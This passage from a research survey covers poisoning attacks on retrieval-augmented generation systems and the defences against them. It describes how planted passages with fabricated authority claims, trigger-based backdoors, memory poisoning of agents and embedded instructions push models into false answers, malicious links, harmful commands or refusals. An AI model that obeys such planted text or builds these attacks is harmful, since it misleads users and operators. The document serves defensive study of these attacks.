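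Passages tuned to one reader worked less well on another. On MS-MARCO with the BGE retriever, passages tuned to Llama3 succeeded on 41 percent of questions when Qwen2 was the reader, compared with 27 percent for untuned passages. Against GPT-4o, a commercial model, the gain was only about 2 points, so tuning passages on a small public model would help an attacker little there.

The paper also reports that passages optimised for one retriever rank well on another, but much of that success doesn't depend on the optimisation. Passages optimised for BGE with Llama3 reached Contriever's top five for 96 percent of questions, slightly below the 98 percent for unoptimised passages. Optimising for Contriever did improve results on BGE, where the share of questions with passages in the top five rose from 70 to 87 percent. Unlike the optimised passages of Zhong and colleagues, these all contained the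 target question, which helps them rank well on an unfamiliar retriever.

Joint optimisation can also serve other objectives. Xu and colleagues describe UniC-RAG, which optimises a small set of passages to affect many different questions, and PR-Attack, which optimises poisoned passages together with a trigger in the prompt so that the attack takes effect only when the trigger appears.

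## What changes with one document, an unknown question or another aim?

PoisonedRAG's attacker plants five passages for each question, knows the question word for word, and wants one particular false answer. Later attacks drop one or more of these assumptions, but most need something else instead, such as access to the retriever's parameters or the chance to test draft passages on the victim's system.

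### One document against the genuine evidence

A single poisoned passage has to compete with genuine evidence. To estimate how much, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used GPT-4o-mini to judge the top five passages for 50 Natural Questions items. For most questions, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer.

CorruptRAG, the attack in that paper, discredits those competing passages with a poisoned passage that describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as confirmed by newer data. The attacker can't see the corpus, but can still undermine the other documents by naming the answer they are likely to contain. One version fills in a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as a short statement of fact, and the attacker tests it on their own model until that model returns the false answer or five attempts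 have failed.

Both versions plant one passage per question, and they succeeded on 84 to 98 percent of questions across three datasets and four readers (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo). The black-box version of PoisonedRAG, when limited to one passage, succeeded on 52 to 83 percent. Its passages reached the top five for at least 97 percent of questions, so most of its failures occurred because the reader relied on other evidence.

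CorruptRAG's attacker must know the correct answer as well as the question. According to the paper, the attacker can't query the reader model but can learn the correct answer by asking the system the target question beforehand. These two assumptions are hard to reconcile. The conflict hardly matters for a public fact, which the attacker can look up, but asking the system might be the only way to learn an answer that comes from a company's internal files.

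*One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that makes the false passage itself more convincing. The attacker has GPT-4 write a passage covering everything the question mentions and how those things relate. The passage also attributes the false answer to a suitable institution and gives a recent date. Full coverage helps most with questions that combine several facts, because a genuine passage often addresses only one of them.

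AuthChain's attacker knows the question and the target answer, plants one document, and sends no queries to the victim. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates, in percent, among six reader models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and DeepSeek-V3.

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG, one passage | AuthChain | AuthChain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49–69 | 85–90 | 87.0 |
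| MS-MARCO | 25–57 | 74–85 | 81.5 |
| Natural Questions | 44–67 | 74–81 | 77.8 |

A separate experiment tested the invented endorsements on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. When half the documents given to GPT-4o were correct, it gave the false answer to 17.9 percent of the questions if the false documents had no endorsement and 55.5 percent if they cited an authority. When three-quarters of the documents were correct, the first figure fell to 2.5 percent, but the second fell only to 46.1 percent.

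Rephrasing the questions changed AuthChain's success rate by at most six points for any reader and dataset, but earlier conversation had a larger effect. After three rounds of related dialogue, the success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 90 to 61 percent on HotpotQA and from 74 to 57 percent on Natural Questions. The researchers suspect that the dialogue sometimes contained support for the correct answer.

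### A false update and a false deduction

*ToxicRAG* uses a document that acknowledges the accepted answer, discredits it with invented events, and claims that several institutions now endorse a new one. In the paper's example, the question is who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The document says that earlier cast lists named Greg Wise, then claims that newly catalogued contracts gave the part to Hugh Grant.

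In ToxicRAG, the attacker plants one document per question and uses a DeepSeek model to supply the accepted answer, write the document, and check whether the document produces the false answer. The attacker never queries the victim, even to learn the correct answer. The attack succeeded on 86 to 91 percent of Natural Questions items, 74 to 80 percent of HotpotQA items and 61 to 63 percent of MS-MARCO items. The four readers were Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

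These results are weak evidence about retrieval because the researchers used very small corpora. For Natural Questions, they indexed 115 to 127 clean passages alongside 100 poisoned ones, so nearly half the corpus was poisoned. The full Natural Questions corpus has about 2.7 million passages. The MS-MARCO test used 9,139 clean passages, and a poisoned document reached the top five for only 66 percent of questions. That is close to the attack's success rate, which suggests retrieval was the main obstacle.

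The researchers also ran each test only once. With Llama 3 as the reader, the success rate on Natural Questions was 88 percent in the main experiment and 71 percent in another experiment with the same stated settings. That 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead of 5 to 9 points over AuthChain on this dataset.

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plants two documents per question and relies on the reader to deduce the false answer. Suppose the attacker wants the system to name Argentina as the winner of the 2018 World Cup. One document claims that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament, and the other claims that the same team won both that tournament and the 2018 World Cup. Neither document says that Argentina won the World Cup, but a reader that accepts both will conclude that it did.

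The two documents both contain fabricated claims, but they may look harmless when a filter examines them separately. Each ends with a short suffix meant to make the reader trust the claim or connect it with the other document. Some suffixes are phrased as instructions, so the attack partly resembles prompt injection.

InceptionRAG's attacker queries the victim's system while preparing the documents. They submit the question with both draft passages and check whether the system returns the false answer. This lets them test drafts without changing the corpus. Zhang and colleagues allow up to 25 queries per question, after a shared search for suffixes that work on many questions. That search also uses the correct answer in its scoring.

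When two of the ten retrieved passages were poisoned, InceptionRAG succeeded on 88.0 percent of Natural Questions items and 90.3 percent of HotpotQA items against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Success rates against GPT-3.5 and Grok 4 Fast ranged from 80 to 87.6 percent. Larger reader models were more vulnerable, which the researchers attribute to stronger reasoning. The comparison with PoisonedRAG isn't entirely fair, because only InceptionRAG's attacker can test drafts on the victim and revise those that fail.

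CorruptRAG, AuthChain, ToxicRAG and InceptionRAG are all black-box attacks if the term means that the attacker can't see the parameters of the victim's models. Zou and colleagues' stricter definition also excludes queries to the victim. AuthChain and ToxicRAG meet this definition, and so does CorruptRAG if the attacker learns the correct answer from another source, but InceptionRAG doesn't.

### When the attacker knows only the topic

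The single-document attacks and InceptionRAG all start from a question the attacker has chosen, but someone who wants to spread a claim about a public figure usually can't list every question people will ask. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) tested how well an attacker could do with less knowledge of the questions but full access to the retriever's parameters.

Their attack, GASLITE, plants a passage that begins with the attacker's chosen statement and continues with words tuned to the retriever. The attacker has a sample of n questions, q₁ to qₙ, and looks for the passage p that maximises

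((1 / n) × Σ f(qᵢ)) · f(p)

The attacker turns the sample questions into embedding vectors, averages them, and searches for a passage whose vector matches that average as closely as possible. To plant several passages, the attacker groups similar questions and tunes one passage for each group.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers on the MS-MARCO corpus of 8.8 million passages. For the topic and general attacks, they measured success on questions the attacker had not seen.

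| What the attacker knows | Passages planted | Questions with a planted passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 per question | 100% for all nine retrievers |
| The topic and a sample of questions about it | 10 per topic | More than 50% for six of the nine |
| A broad sample of questions on many subjects | 100 in total | 5–20% for most retrievers |

The topic attack is the most relevant to someone promoting a particular claim. Ben-Tov and Sharif used eight topics, including Harry Potter, and gave the attacker half of the questions about each one. They found that the attacker could also use invented sample questions instead of real ones. Ten passages make up about one millionth of this corpus, so the attacker can reach unseen questions by planting few documents.

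The results varied widely between retrievers. With Contriever, a single passage reached the top ten for every unseen question about a topic. The tests of CorruptRAG, AuthChain and InceptionRAG also use Contriever by default, so other retrievers might retrieve those attacks' passages less often.

Knowing the exact question also helped less when the planted statement was unrelated to it, as with the toxic remarks in the first test. Adding copies of the question to these remarks, instead of tuned words, put them in the top ten for 31 to 96 percent of questions, depending on the retriever. PoisonedRAG's passages are easier to retrieve because their false claims are already about the question.

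These tests measure only whether the retriever returns a planted passage. The reader model might not use that passage, particularly when the attacker's statement doesn't answer the question, so GASLITE's percentages aren't comparable with the success rates of the single-document attacks.

### One harmful response for many questions

*UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also measured the effect on responses. Its attacker has access to the retriever's parameters and plants 100 documents to attack 500 questions on mixed subjects. As in GASLITE, the attacker groups similar questions and tunes one document for each group, but UniC-RAG keeps the groups about equal in size because a document tuned for too many questions works poorly.

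A document aimed at several questions can't easily give a false answer to each. "Tim Cook" is a wrong answer to "Who runs OpenAI?", but makes no sense for most other questions. UniC-RAG therefore aims for a response that would suit any question, such as a link to a malicious website, a harmful computer command or a refusal. By default, its documents contain planted instructions, so the results provide little evidence of how well false claims would work.

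Across four corpora of 3.7 million to 47.8 million passages, the system gave the attacker's link for 68 to 92 percent of questions when it used Llama 3 8B as the reader and retrieved 5 to 20 passages. Success usually rose when the system retrieved more passages. All the documents contain the same instruction, so a document tuned for a different group of questions can still help the attacker. Geng and colleagues also report high success rates for three other Llama models and three GPT models.

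The paper compares the attack with a simpler one to show what the attacker gains from knowing the retriever's parameters. In the simpler attack, each document contains a copy of one question and the same kind of instruction, so the attacker doesn't need the parameters. The table gives success rates in percent with five passages retrieved.

| Corpus | UniC-RAG, 100 documents | Copied questions, 500 documents |
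|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 82.2 | 97.2 |
| HotpotQA | 90.8 | 100.0 |
| MS-MARCO | 73.2 | 84.0 |
| Wikipedia | 68.2 | 93.2 |

Access to the retriever let the attacker use a fifth as many documents, but the attack succeeded less often on every corpus. An attacker who can easily publish 500 pages would do better with copied questions. UniC-RAG is more useful to someone who can add only a limited number of documents.

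The attacker in the main UniC-RAG experiments knows all 500 questions, yet Xu and colleagues group UniC-RAG with attacks that don't assume the exact future question. The UniC-RAG paper also describes an attacker who has to use a different set of questions, and it tests rephrased versions of the known ones. With five passages retrieved, rephrasing lowered the attack's success rate from 73.2 to 53.4 percent on MS-MARCO, but by less than seven percentage points on Natural Questions and Wikipedia, and not at all on HotpotQA. A rephrased question has the same meaning as the original, so this test is much easier for the attacker than an unfamiliar question would be.

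An attacker may also not need to know the retriever's parameters. Xu and colleagues describe MIRAGE, an attack that simulates different kinds of users to predict what they might ask, then adapts its passages using black-box feedback.

### Attacks set off by a trigger

An attacker can also avoid predicting whole questions by choosing a word or phrase that triggers the attack. The attacker wants the retriever to return the poisoned document when a question contains this trigger and not otherwise. Security researchers call this a backdoor attack.

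Phantom and BadRAG both work this way. When the trigger appears, Phantom can make the system give biased or harmful answers, and BadRAG can make it refuse to answer or reveal private information. *One Shot Dominance* classifies both as white-box attacks, so these attackers also need more access to the system but less knowledge of the question. Geng and colleagues describe a more demanding attack, TrojanRAG, in which the attacker fine-tunes the retriever to connect the trigger with the poisoned text. The attacker would then have to get the operator to use the altered retriever.

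AgentPoison targets the memory of an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks. The agent stores records of earlier work and retrieves them when it is given a similar task. A poisoned record can therefore change the agent's actions as well as its answers.

The realism of a trigger attack depends partly on who supplies the trigger. An attacker who uses an odd string of characters has to type it or trick someone else into typing it. Ordinary users will include a company's name in their questions, so an attack triggered by one is much like GASLITE's attack on a topic. The main difference is that a trigger attack is also meant to keep the document out of unrelated results, which makes the document harder for an operator to discover with routine test questions.

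An evaluation of this aim needs to measure how often the retriever returns the document when the trigger is present and how often it does so when the trigger is absent. A document returned for every question would have a high success rate on questions with the trigger, but the attack wouldn't be selective.

### Making the system refuse

In *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov introduced jamming, in which a planted document makes the system decline to answer. The attacker doesn't have to invent a plausible false answer or know the correct one. A competitor could use jamming to make a company's chatbot useless.

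*One Shot Dominance* lists jamming as a white-box attack, but the version Geng and colleagues ran doesn't need the parameters of the victim's models. It copies the target question into a document and adds ready-made text meant to cause a refusal, so the attacker needs the exact wording of each question and one document per question. This is the same method as the copied-question attack in their comparison, with a refusal in place of the link.

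Geng and colleagues also used refusal as one of UniC-RAG's aims. The table shows the percentage success rates on HotpotQA for each kind of aim, with the range across different planted texts.

| Aim | 5 passages retrieved | 20 passages retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Show a malicious link | 81–98 | 83–99 |
| Produce a harmful command | 46–57 | 63–73 |
| Refuse to answer | 85–86 | 94–98 |

The harmful commands were the hardest outputs to obtain. The retriever returned the documents containing them somewhat less often, but still for at least 87.6 percent of questions when it retrieved five passages, so the reader must often have received the command without repeating it. The attacker's aim can therefore change the success rate considerably even with the same retrieval method.

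The attacker's aim also changes how researchers have to count successes. Geng and colleagues searched responses for a particular link or command. A refusal has no fixed wording, so to detect refusals they used a method from Shafran and colleagues in which a language model reads the question and the response and decides whether the system answered.

An evaluator also has to check how the system responded before the attack. If it already refused some questions because the corpus lacked an answer, those refusals aren't evidence that the attack worked. The jamming attacker fails when the system gives a wrong answer instead of refusing, even though exact match counts both as errors.

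### Shifting an opinion

FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG are meant to influence the position a system takes on a contested topic. Xu and colleagues group them with attacks that steer the stance of an answer. Such a topic may have no correct answer to compare the response with, and the attacker may be satisfied if the response becomes only slightly more favourable to one side.

This calls for a measure of change. Suppose an evaluator asks four questions about banning cars from a city centre and scores each answer −1 if it opposes a ban, 0 if it is balanced and 1 if it supports one. Before the attack, the scores are −1, 0, 0 and 1, averaging 0. Afterwards they are 0, 0, 1 and 1, averaging 0.5. The answers have moved towards supporting a ban, but an attack success rate that counted only switches from opposing a ban to supporting one would be zero.

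The result depends on how the evaluator judges stance, and small changes could come from ordinary variation between responses. Checking individual facts might not reveal the attack, because an answer could contain only true statements and still favour one side by leaving out the other side's arguments.

### The attacks compared

The table lists each attacker's access to the victim's models. Most attackers can also use their own language models. The table shows jamming as Geng and colleagues ran it, and a dash marks a detail missing from Xu and colleagues' brief description.

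| Attack | Aim | Knowledge | Access to the victim's models | Documents planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG | Chosen false answer | Exact question and correct answer | None, apart from a possible query to learn the correct answer | 1 per question |
| AuthChain | Chosen false answer | Exact question | None | 1 per question |
| ToxicRAG | Chosen false answer | Exact question | None; tests drafts on the attacker's own model | 1 per question |
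| InceptionRAG | Chosen false answer | Exact question and correct answer | Up to 25 queries per question, plus a shared search | 2 per question |
| GASLITE | Chosen statement in the top results | Exact question, topic or broad sample of questions | Retriever's parameters | 1 per question, 10 per topic or 100 for general questions |
| UniC-RAG | Link, command or refusal | Full set of questions in the main tests | Retriever's parameters | 100 for 500 questions |
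| MIRAGE | Misleading answers | Predicted questions | Black-box feedback | — |
| Phantom | Biased or harmful answers | Trigger | Retriever's parameters | — |
| BadRAG | Refusal or disclosure of private information | Trigger | Retriever's parameters | — |
| AgentPoison | Changed plans or actions | Trigger | — | — |
| Jamming | Refusal | Exact question | None | 1 per question |
| FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG | Shifted opinion | Contested topic | — | — |

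## Do passages that mislead machines also mislead people?

Reit, the setting that did the most damage in 2023, produces numbered lists of near-identical sentences. In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan and colleagues write that this text influences machines more than text from the other settings does, even though people notice it more easily. They conclude that different qualities influence people and machines, which is a problem for defences designed around human readers. Pan and colleagues didn't test whether people notice Reit's text more easily, but the claim is plausible, since few people would take one of its lists for a normal article.

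### What the human studies tested

Pan and colleagues tested people only on CtrlGen, the setting in which a model writes an article around a false answer. Three college students each rated 50 CtrlGen documents and the 50 most relevant Wikipedia passages on a four-point scale. On average, they told the two apart with 57 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. All three did much better in the second half of the test, so Pan and colleagues suggest that 57 percent may overstate people's ability. The improvement could also mean that people learn to recognise these documents with a little practice, as a regular moderator might.

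The test suggests that CtrlGen documents are hard to tell apart from Wikipedia text. But it included no Reit documents, so it can't show that the most damaging text is the easiest to notice.

Du and colleagues ran a larger test with text from GROVER, an older news-writing model. For each of 1,000 claims, they showed three crowd workers five pieces of retrieved evidence and asked which ones a machine had written. The workers caught 23.6 percent of the machine-written evidence (the recall), and 48.6 percent of what they flagged was machine-written (the precision). The recall is easier to interpret, because precision depends on the share of the evidence that was machine-written. Someone flagging at random would get a precision equal to that share.

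Short extracts also give people fewer clues than whole articles do. GROVER sometimes drifted from the claim it was given, which would be easier to notice in a full article. Du and colleagues expect trained workers to do better.

Both tests measured whether people recognised machine-written text, not whether they believed it. Chen and Shu came closer to measuring belief. They asked ten crowd workers to label news items as factual or nonfactual based only on reading them, and gave GPT-4 a similar task. The table shows the percentage of false items that the workers and GPT-4 identified. The human-written items are false stories from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and ChatGPT produced the next three kinds from the same pool of stories.

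| False items | Closest 2023 setting | Workers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | None | 40.7 | 48.6 |
| Paraphrased | Reit, loosely | 38.4 | 41.7 |
| Rewritten to be more convincing | None | 24.2 | 34.8 |
| News article expanded from a false sentence | CtrlGen | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| Hallucinated news | GenRead | 9.6 | 10.0 |

Both the workers and GPT-4 were much worse at identifying expanded articles than the human-written originals. Amirshahi and colleagues' false articles written from scratch also did the most damage to reader models, so this style seems to mislead both people and models. Paraphrasing made little difference to the workers, but it is only loosely comparable to Reit.

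The workers identified 34.3 percent of the items in which ChatGPT had introduced errors into a factual story. This method is the closest to Revise. Hallucinated news was the hardest to identify. Chen and Shu attribute this to small false details, such as names and dates, which a person can't easily catch by reading.

Whether machine-written misinformation was harder to detect than human-written misinformation depended on the subject. GPT-4 caught 52.7 percent of human-written COVID-19 misinformation but only 27.5 percent of the machine-expanded versions. It caught about 4 or 5 percent of false celebrity stories, whether people or machines had written them.

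Chen and Shu scored only false items, so a worker who labelled everything nonfactual would have scored 100 percent. The low scores could therefore reflect either a general readiness to believe fluent news or an inability to tell true stories from false ones.

*The Facade of Truth* (2026) uses a credibility scale instead. Two experts in misinformation detection rated 200 pieces of generated deceptive evidence from 1 (unreliable) to 5 (highly credible). The study counts a rating of 3 or more as credible, but its guidelines describe a 3 as "somewhat trustworthy but not fully convincing", so evidence can qualify without persuading anyone.

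### What reader models find convincing

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which features of a text sway a reader model. They collected web pages that disagreed about questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave the model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which side it took. Each paragraph was paired in turn with at least five opposing paragraphs, in both orders, and its win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model agreed with it.

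A paragraph's similarity to the question strongly predicted its win rate for every model except GPT-4. Readability made no difference. When Wan and colleagues edited the paragraphs, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered the win rate, but adding one line at the top to state that the text was about the question raised it substantially.

Wan and colleagues' result suggests that the question at the top of PoisonedRAG's black-box passages helps them influence the reader model as well as get retrieved, as Zou and colleagues had suspected. The result is also consistent with Reit's strong effect on reader models.

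Wan and colleagues compared the models with earlier research on how people assess websites, rather than asking people to judge the same paragraphs, so the contrast between people and machines is indirect. They also tested models from 2023, including Llama 2 and Claude Instant, and told them to use only the supplied text. The paragraphs came without web addresses or publication dates, which removed some of the clues people use.

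Models do respond to a source when researchers name it, which qualifies the 2024 finding that they largely ignore signs of credibility. In the 2026 experiments by Schuster and colleagues, the models together ranked governments above newspapers and newspapers above individuals. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual source, and models also favoured more popular outlets. However, an attacker can easily name an official source, and AuthChain exploits this with invented endorsements. A reader model that works only from the retrieved passages can't check, as a person could, whether the institution really made the statement.

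### Reader models and generated passages

Reader models may also favour text that a language model wrote. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. For each question, the model received a Wikipedia passage and a background passage generated with the GenRead method. The passages were about equally long, and only one led to the correct answer.

When only the generated passage was right, the models answered 71 to 95 percent of questions correctly. When only the Wikipedia passage was right, they answered 15 to 22 percent correctly, even though they had answered all of those questions correctly from the Wikipedia passage alone. The false passages weren't written to mislead anyone, so accidental errors can have this effect too.

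GPT-3.5 may have favored the generated passages because they repeated the answers it would give without any passage. To check this, the researchers selected questions for which the model's own answer differed from the answers in both passages. GPT-3.5 still followed its generated passage on 68 percent of these Natural Questions items and the Wikipedia passage on 13 percent.

The study found better support for two other explanations. Generated passages shared more words with the question, and the preference for them was stronger where this gap was larger. They were also complete, whereas the Wikipedia passages were fragments of longer articles. The researchers measured the preference as

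(g − r) / (g + r)

where g is the share of answers that follow the generated passage and r the share that follow the retrieved one. A value of 1 means that the model always follows the generated passage. When the researchers replaced the complete passages with the openings of longer generated documents, the preference fell from 0.75 to 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.26 for the larger Llama 2 model. Cutting off the last sentence midway made little further difference.

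Completeness probably affects the four settings differently. A long CtrlGen article loses some of the advantage of being complete when the system cuts it into 100-word passages, but a Reit list can lose half its sentences and still contain several complete statements of the false answer.

### Do retrievers prefer machine-written text?

Several studies have found that dense retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, which researchers call source bias. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes this to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of n words,

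perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ))

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to each word after reading the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity, and the paper argues that retrievers overrate such text.

Two studies from 2026 found that retrievers' bias toward LLM-generated text depends on training. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) mixed human-written documents with their Llama 2 rewrites in one corpus. Before the retriever Contriever was trained on labelled data, its top result for a SciFact claim was a relevant human-written document 27.7 percent of the time and a relevant rewrite 22.7 percent. After training on MS MARCO, the figures were 24.0 and 31.0 percent. The preference reversed in the same way on Natural Questions.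 Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity using the retriever's own network and found that it agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on passages labelled as relevant favoured machine-written text on every dataset, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. General-purpose embedding models such as BGE and E5 showed no consistent preference, and one, BCE, usually favoured human-written text.

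Huang and colleagues found a likely cause in the training data. The passages labelled relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more fluent and to use more specific words than the rest of the collection, and machine-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same ways. A retriever can therefore learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance. Perplexity still plays a small part in this account. Its correlation with the retrievers' scores was between −0.021 and −0.033.

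An attacker who doesn't know how the operator's retriever was trained can't count on source bias. Using the question's words is a more dependable way to rank high. These studies compared passages with the same meaning, so they provide no evidence that retrievers favour false statements over true ones.

### Detecting the text automatically

A program might be able to recognise generated passages even if people can't. Pan and colleagues trained a classifier to separate machine-written passages from human-written ones and measured its performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen machine-written passage a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 50 percent, and perfect separation gives 100 percent.

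The researchers trained one version on passages retrieved for 80 percent of the NQ-1500 questions and tested it on the rest. They trained another on Wikipedia-style text from GPT-3 to simulate an operator with no examples of the attack.

| Setting | AUROC, trained on similar passages | AUROC, trained on other GPT-3 text |
|---|---|---|
| CtrlGen | 99.7 | 64.8 |
| Revise | 91.4 | 50.7 |
| Reit | 99.8 | 52.6 |

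When the classifier was trained on similar passages, Revise was the hardest to detect, probably because much of each passage was still human writing. When it was trained on different data, it did little better than guessing on Revise or Reit. It had presumably learned how GPT-3 continues a Wikipedia article, which doesn't help it detect a list of repeated claims. A simple check for repeated sentences might do better on Reit.

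Even a classifier with a very high AUROC can be impractical for screening a whole corpus. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of genuine passages, it would raise about 210,000 false alarms in the Wikipedia corpus of 21 million passages, compared with some 1,700 CtrlGen passages. Checking only the passages retrieved for each question would involve far fewer genuine ones.

A perplexity filter needs no training examples. It rejects text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict, so it is suited to catching attacks that tune a passage word by word and leave it looking random. Zou and colleagues tested such a filter on PoisonedRAG and found that a threshold strict enough to catch most poisoned passages also rejected many clean ones. PoisonedRAG's false claims are fluent, and its black-box version adds only an ordinary question to them. The white-box version was slightly easier to detect.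 A Reit list would probably also be hard to filter out, since a language model can predict most of the later sentences from the earlier ones.

### Authorship and falsehood

Pan and colleagues trained what they call a misinformation detector to distinguish machine-written text from human-written text, so it would flag a correct GenRead passage and accept a lie written by a person. As more people use language models to write or edit accurate pages, removing all machine-written text would remove more good evidence.

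Falsehoods are hard to detect from the text alone, without a reliable source to compare them with, and GPT-4 often failed to do so in the study by Chen and Shu. Asking it to reason step by step raised its detection of human-written PolitiFact falsehoods from 48.6 to 62.6 percent and of the expanded articles from 22.0 to 41.6 percent. The study did not score GPT-4 on true stories, so these gains may have come with more false alarms.

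### Which passages have to get past a person?

Users of a question-answering system often read only its answer. In the Fauci example, a reader model misled by the Reit list answers "50 percent", which doesn't show users how odd the source looked. Reit therefore doesn't need to convince people if the operator collects documents automatically and users don't open the sources. On Wikipedia, however, an editor would probably delete a list that makes the same claim ten times.

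CtrlGen is better suited to places where people review new material. It also helps the attacker when a user checks the source, because the user finds an ordinary-looking article that supports the false answer. PoisonedRAG's black-box passages fall in between. Each is a question followed by a short answer, which could pass for an entry on a help page but would look out of place in a news report.

A document altered under Revise may read well, but anyone who has the original can compare the two. Revise is therefore riskier for the attacker in a company's files, where colleagues may know the document, than on a website that few people visit.

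Only the person who publishes the text has to miss GenRead's errors. That person would probably miss many of them, since the workers in Chen and Shu's study accepted about nine in ten hallucinated news items.

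## Which defences work against which attacker?

Detectors of machine-written text do poorly on styles they weren't trained on, and ordinary perplexity filters miss fluent passages. Most other defences depend on the attacker being limited in some way, such as planting only a few passages or habitually copying the question. Such a defence can do very well in one test and fail against an attacker without that limit.

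### Warning the reader or taking a vote

Pan and colleagues tested two defences that leave the corpus and retriever unchanged. The first adds a warning to the reader's instructions that a small part of the passages may be misleading. The second divides the passages into five groups of ten by relevance, has the reader answer from each group separately, and returns the most common answer.

The table gives exact match in percent on NQ-1500 with DPR as the retriever. The clean score was 37.13.

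| Setting | No defence | Warning | Voting | Share of the loss that voting recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CtrlGen | 30.07 | 32.53 (+8%) | 33.33 (+11%) | 46% |
| Revise | 27.33 | 25.47 (−7%) | 30.67 (+12%) | 34% |
| Reit | 23.67 | 23.67 (0%) | 29.00 (+23%) | 40% |

The last column divides the gain from voting by the original loss. For Reit, voting recovered 5.33 of the 13.46 points lost.

The warning states that some passages are false but gives the reader model no way to identify them. Pan and colleagues averaged results over five wordings. In a smaller test on 300 questions, the five wordings scored between 26.33 and 28.22 percent across the three settings, close to the system's average of 27.02 percent without a warning on the full set. The reader was text-davinci-003, and newer models follow instructions better. However, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *TriShieldRAG* that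 CorruptRAG, a one-document attack tested on models up to GPT-4o, also remained largely effective against an instruction-based defence.

Voting limits how many answers a false passage can influence. If both Reit passages for a question fall into the same group, they affect only one vote in five. But the comparison favours voting, because the five voters received 50 passages between them and the baseline appears to have received only ten. Pan and colleagues label the baseline as FiD with 50 passages, but its scores are identical to those of GPT-3.5 with ten. Some of the gain may come from the extra passages. They also report the best of several voting configurations and give no score for voting on the clean corpus. Voting also takes about five times as much computation per question.

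### An attacker who leaves other sources alone

Facts about well-known subjects usually appear in several places. If someone changes Barack Obama's birthplace on his Wikipedia page, his mother's page may still give the correct one. In *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022) built a defence on this redundancy.

Their attacker edits existing pages. For each question, the researchers used Longpre and colleagues' method to replace the correct answer with a wrong one throughout 1 to 100 of the Wikipedia pages the system had retrieved. The defence then has GPT-3 write about ten new questions, worded as differently as possible, that should lead to the same answer. The system retrieves 100 passages for each. For "In which year did Picasso die?", one of the new questions asks for his cause of death. That question has a different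 answer, but this does little harm because the system uses it only to find passages and still answers the original question.

The system chooses between the resulting answers with a measure called Confidence from Answer Redundancy:

1. The reader answers from the passages retrieved for the original question.
2. If more than five of those passages contain the answer, the system keeps it.
3. If not, the reader answers again from each new set of passages. The system discards answers that appear in five or fewer passages of their set and takes a majority vote among the rest.

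Weller and colleagues counted only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. On Natural Questions, one altered page lowered the FiD reader's exact match from 100 to 50.1 percent. The defence improved scores by up to 14 points on this dataset and by up to 19.4 points on TriviaQA, where exact match rose from 13.8 to 33.2 percent with 100 altered pages. Even one new question helped. The researchers expect the defence to work less well on obscure subjects, and it would probably do little for a company whose files state a fact only once.

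The confidence measure counts how often an answer appears, whether or not it is true. An attacker who gets six passages with the same false answer into the top 100 could make the system confident in that answer, and the system would then never use the new questions. PoisonedRAG usually injects five passages, one too few to do this.

An attacker can also write passages that match many phrasings of the question. The new searches would then return more poisoned passages, and the false answer could win the vote. This may take little effort, since rewording the question barely weakened AuthChain, and Mohanty and colleagues cite success rates of 79 to 93 percent for PoisonedRAG after paraphrasing. But Weller and colleagues used looser paraphrases than those tests did, and did not test an attacker who anticipated the new questions.

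### An attacker limited to a few retrieved passages

RobustRAG, the defence in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), also has the reader answer from separate groups of passages. It adds a certificate, a proof that the system will answer accurately if no more than a stated number of retrieved passages are corrupted. The proof relies on each passage belonging to only one group, so a corrupted passage can't affect the answers from the other groups.

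A simple vote shows where the limit comes from. Suppose that c groups give the correct answer on clean passages, r groups give the most common wrong answer, and the attacker controls t groups. In the worst case, all t groups switch from the correct answer to the wrong one. The correct answer still wins if

c − t > r + t, or t < (c − r) / 2

RobustRAG's own methods for combining answers are more complicated, because "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha" should count as the same mountain.

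In the lighthouse example, suppose the system retrieves five passages and the reader answers from each passage separately. Passages that give no date add no vote. The table shows the votes for 1887 and 1902 when each poisoned passage displaces a genuine one that supports 1887, as long as any remain.

| Poisoned passages | Four passages originally supported 1887 | Two passages originally supported 1887 |
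|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4–0 | 2–0 |
| 1 | 3–1 | 1–1 |
| 2 | 2–2 | 0–2 |
| 3 | 1–3 | 0–3 |

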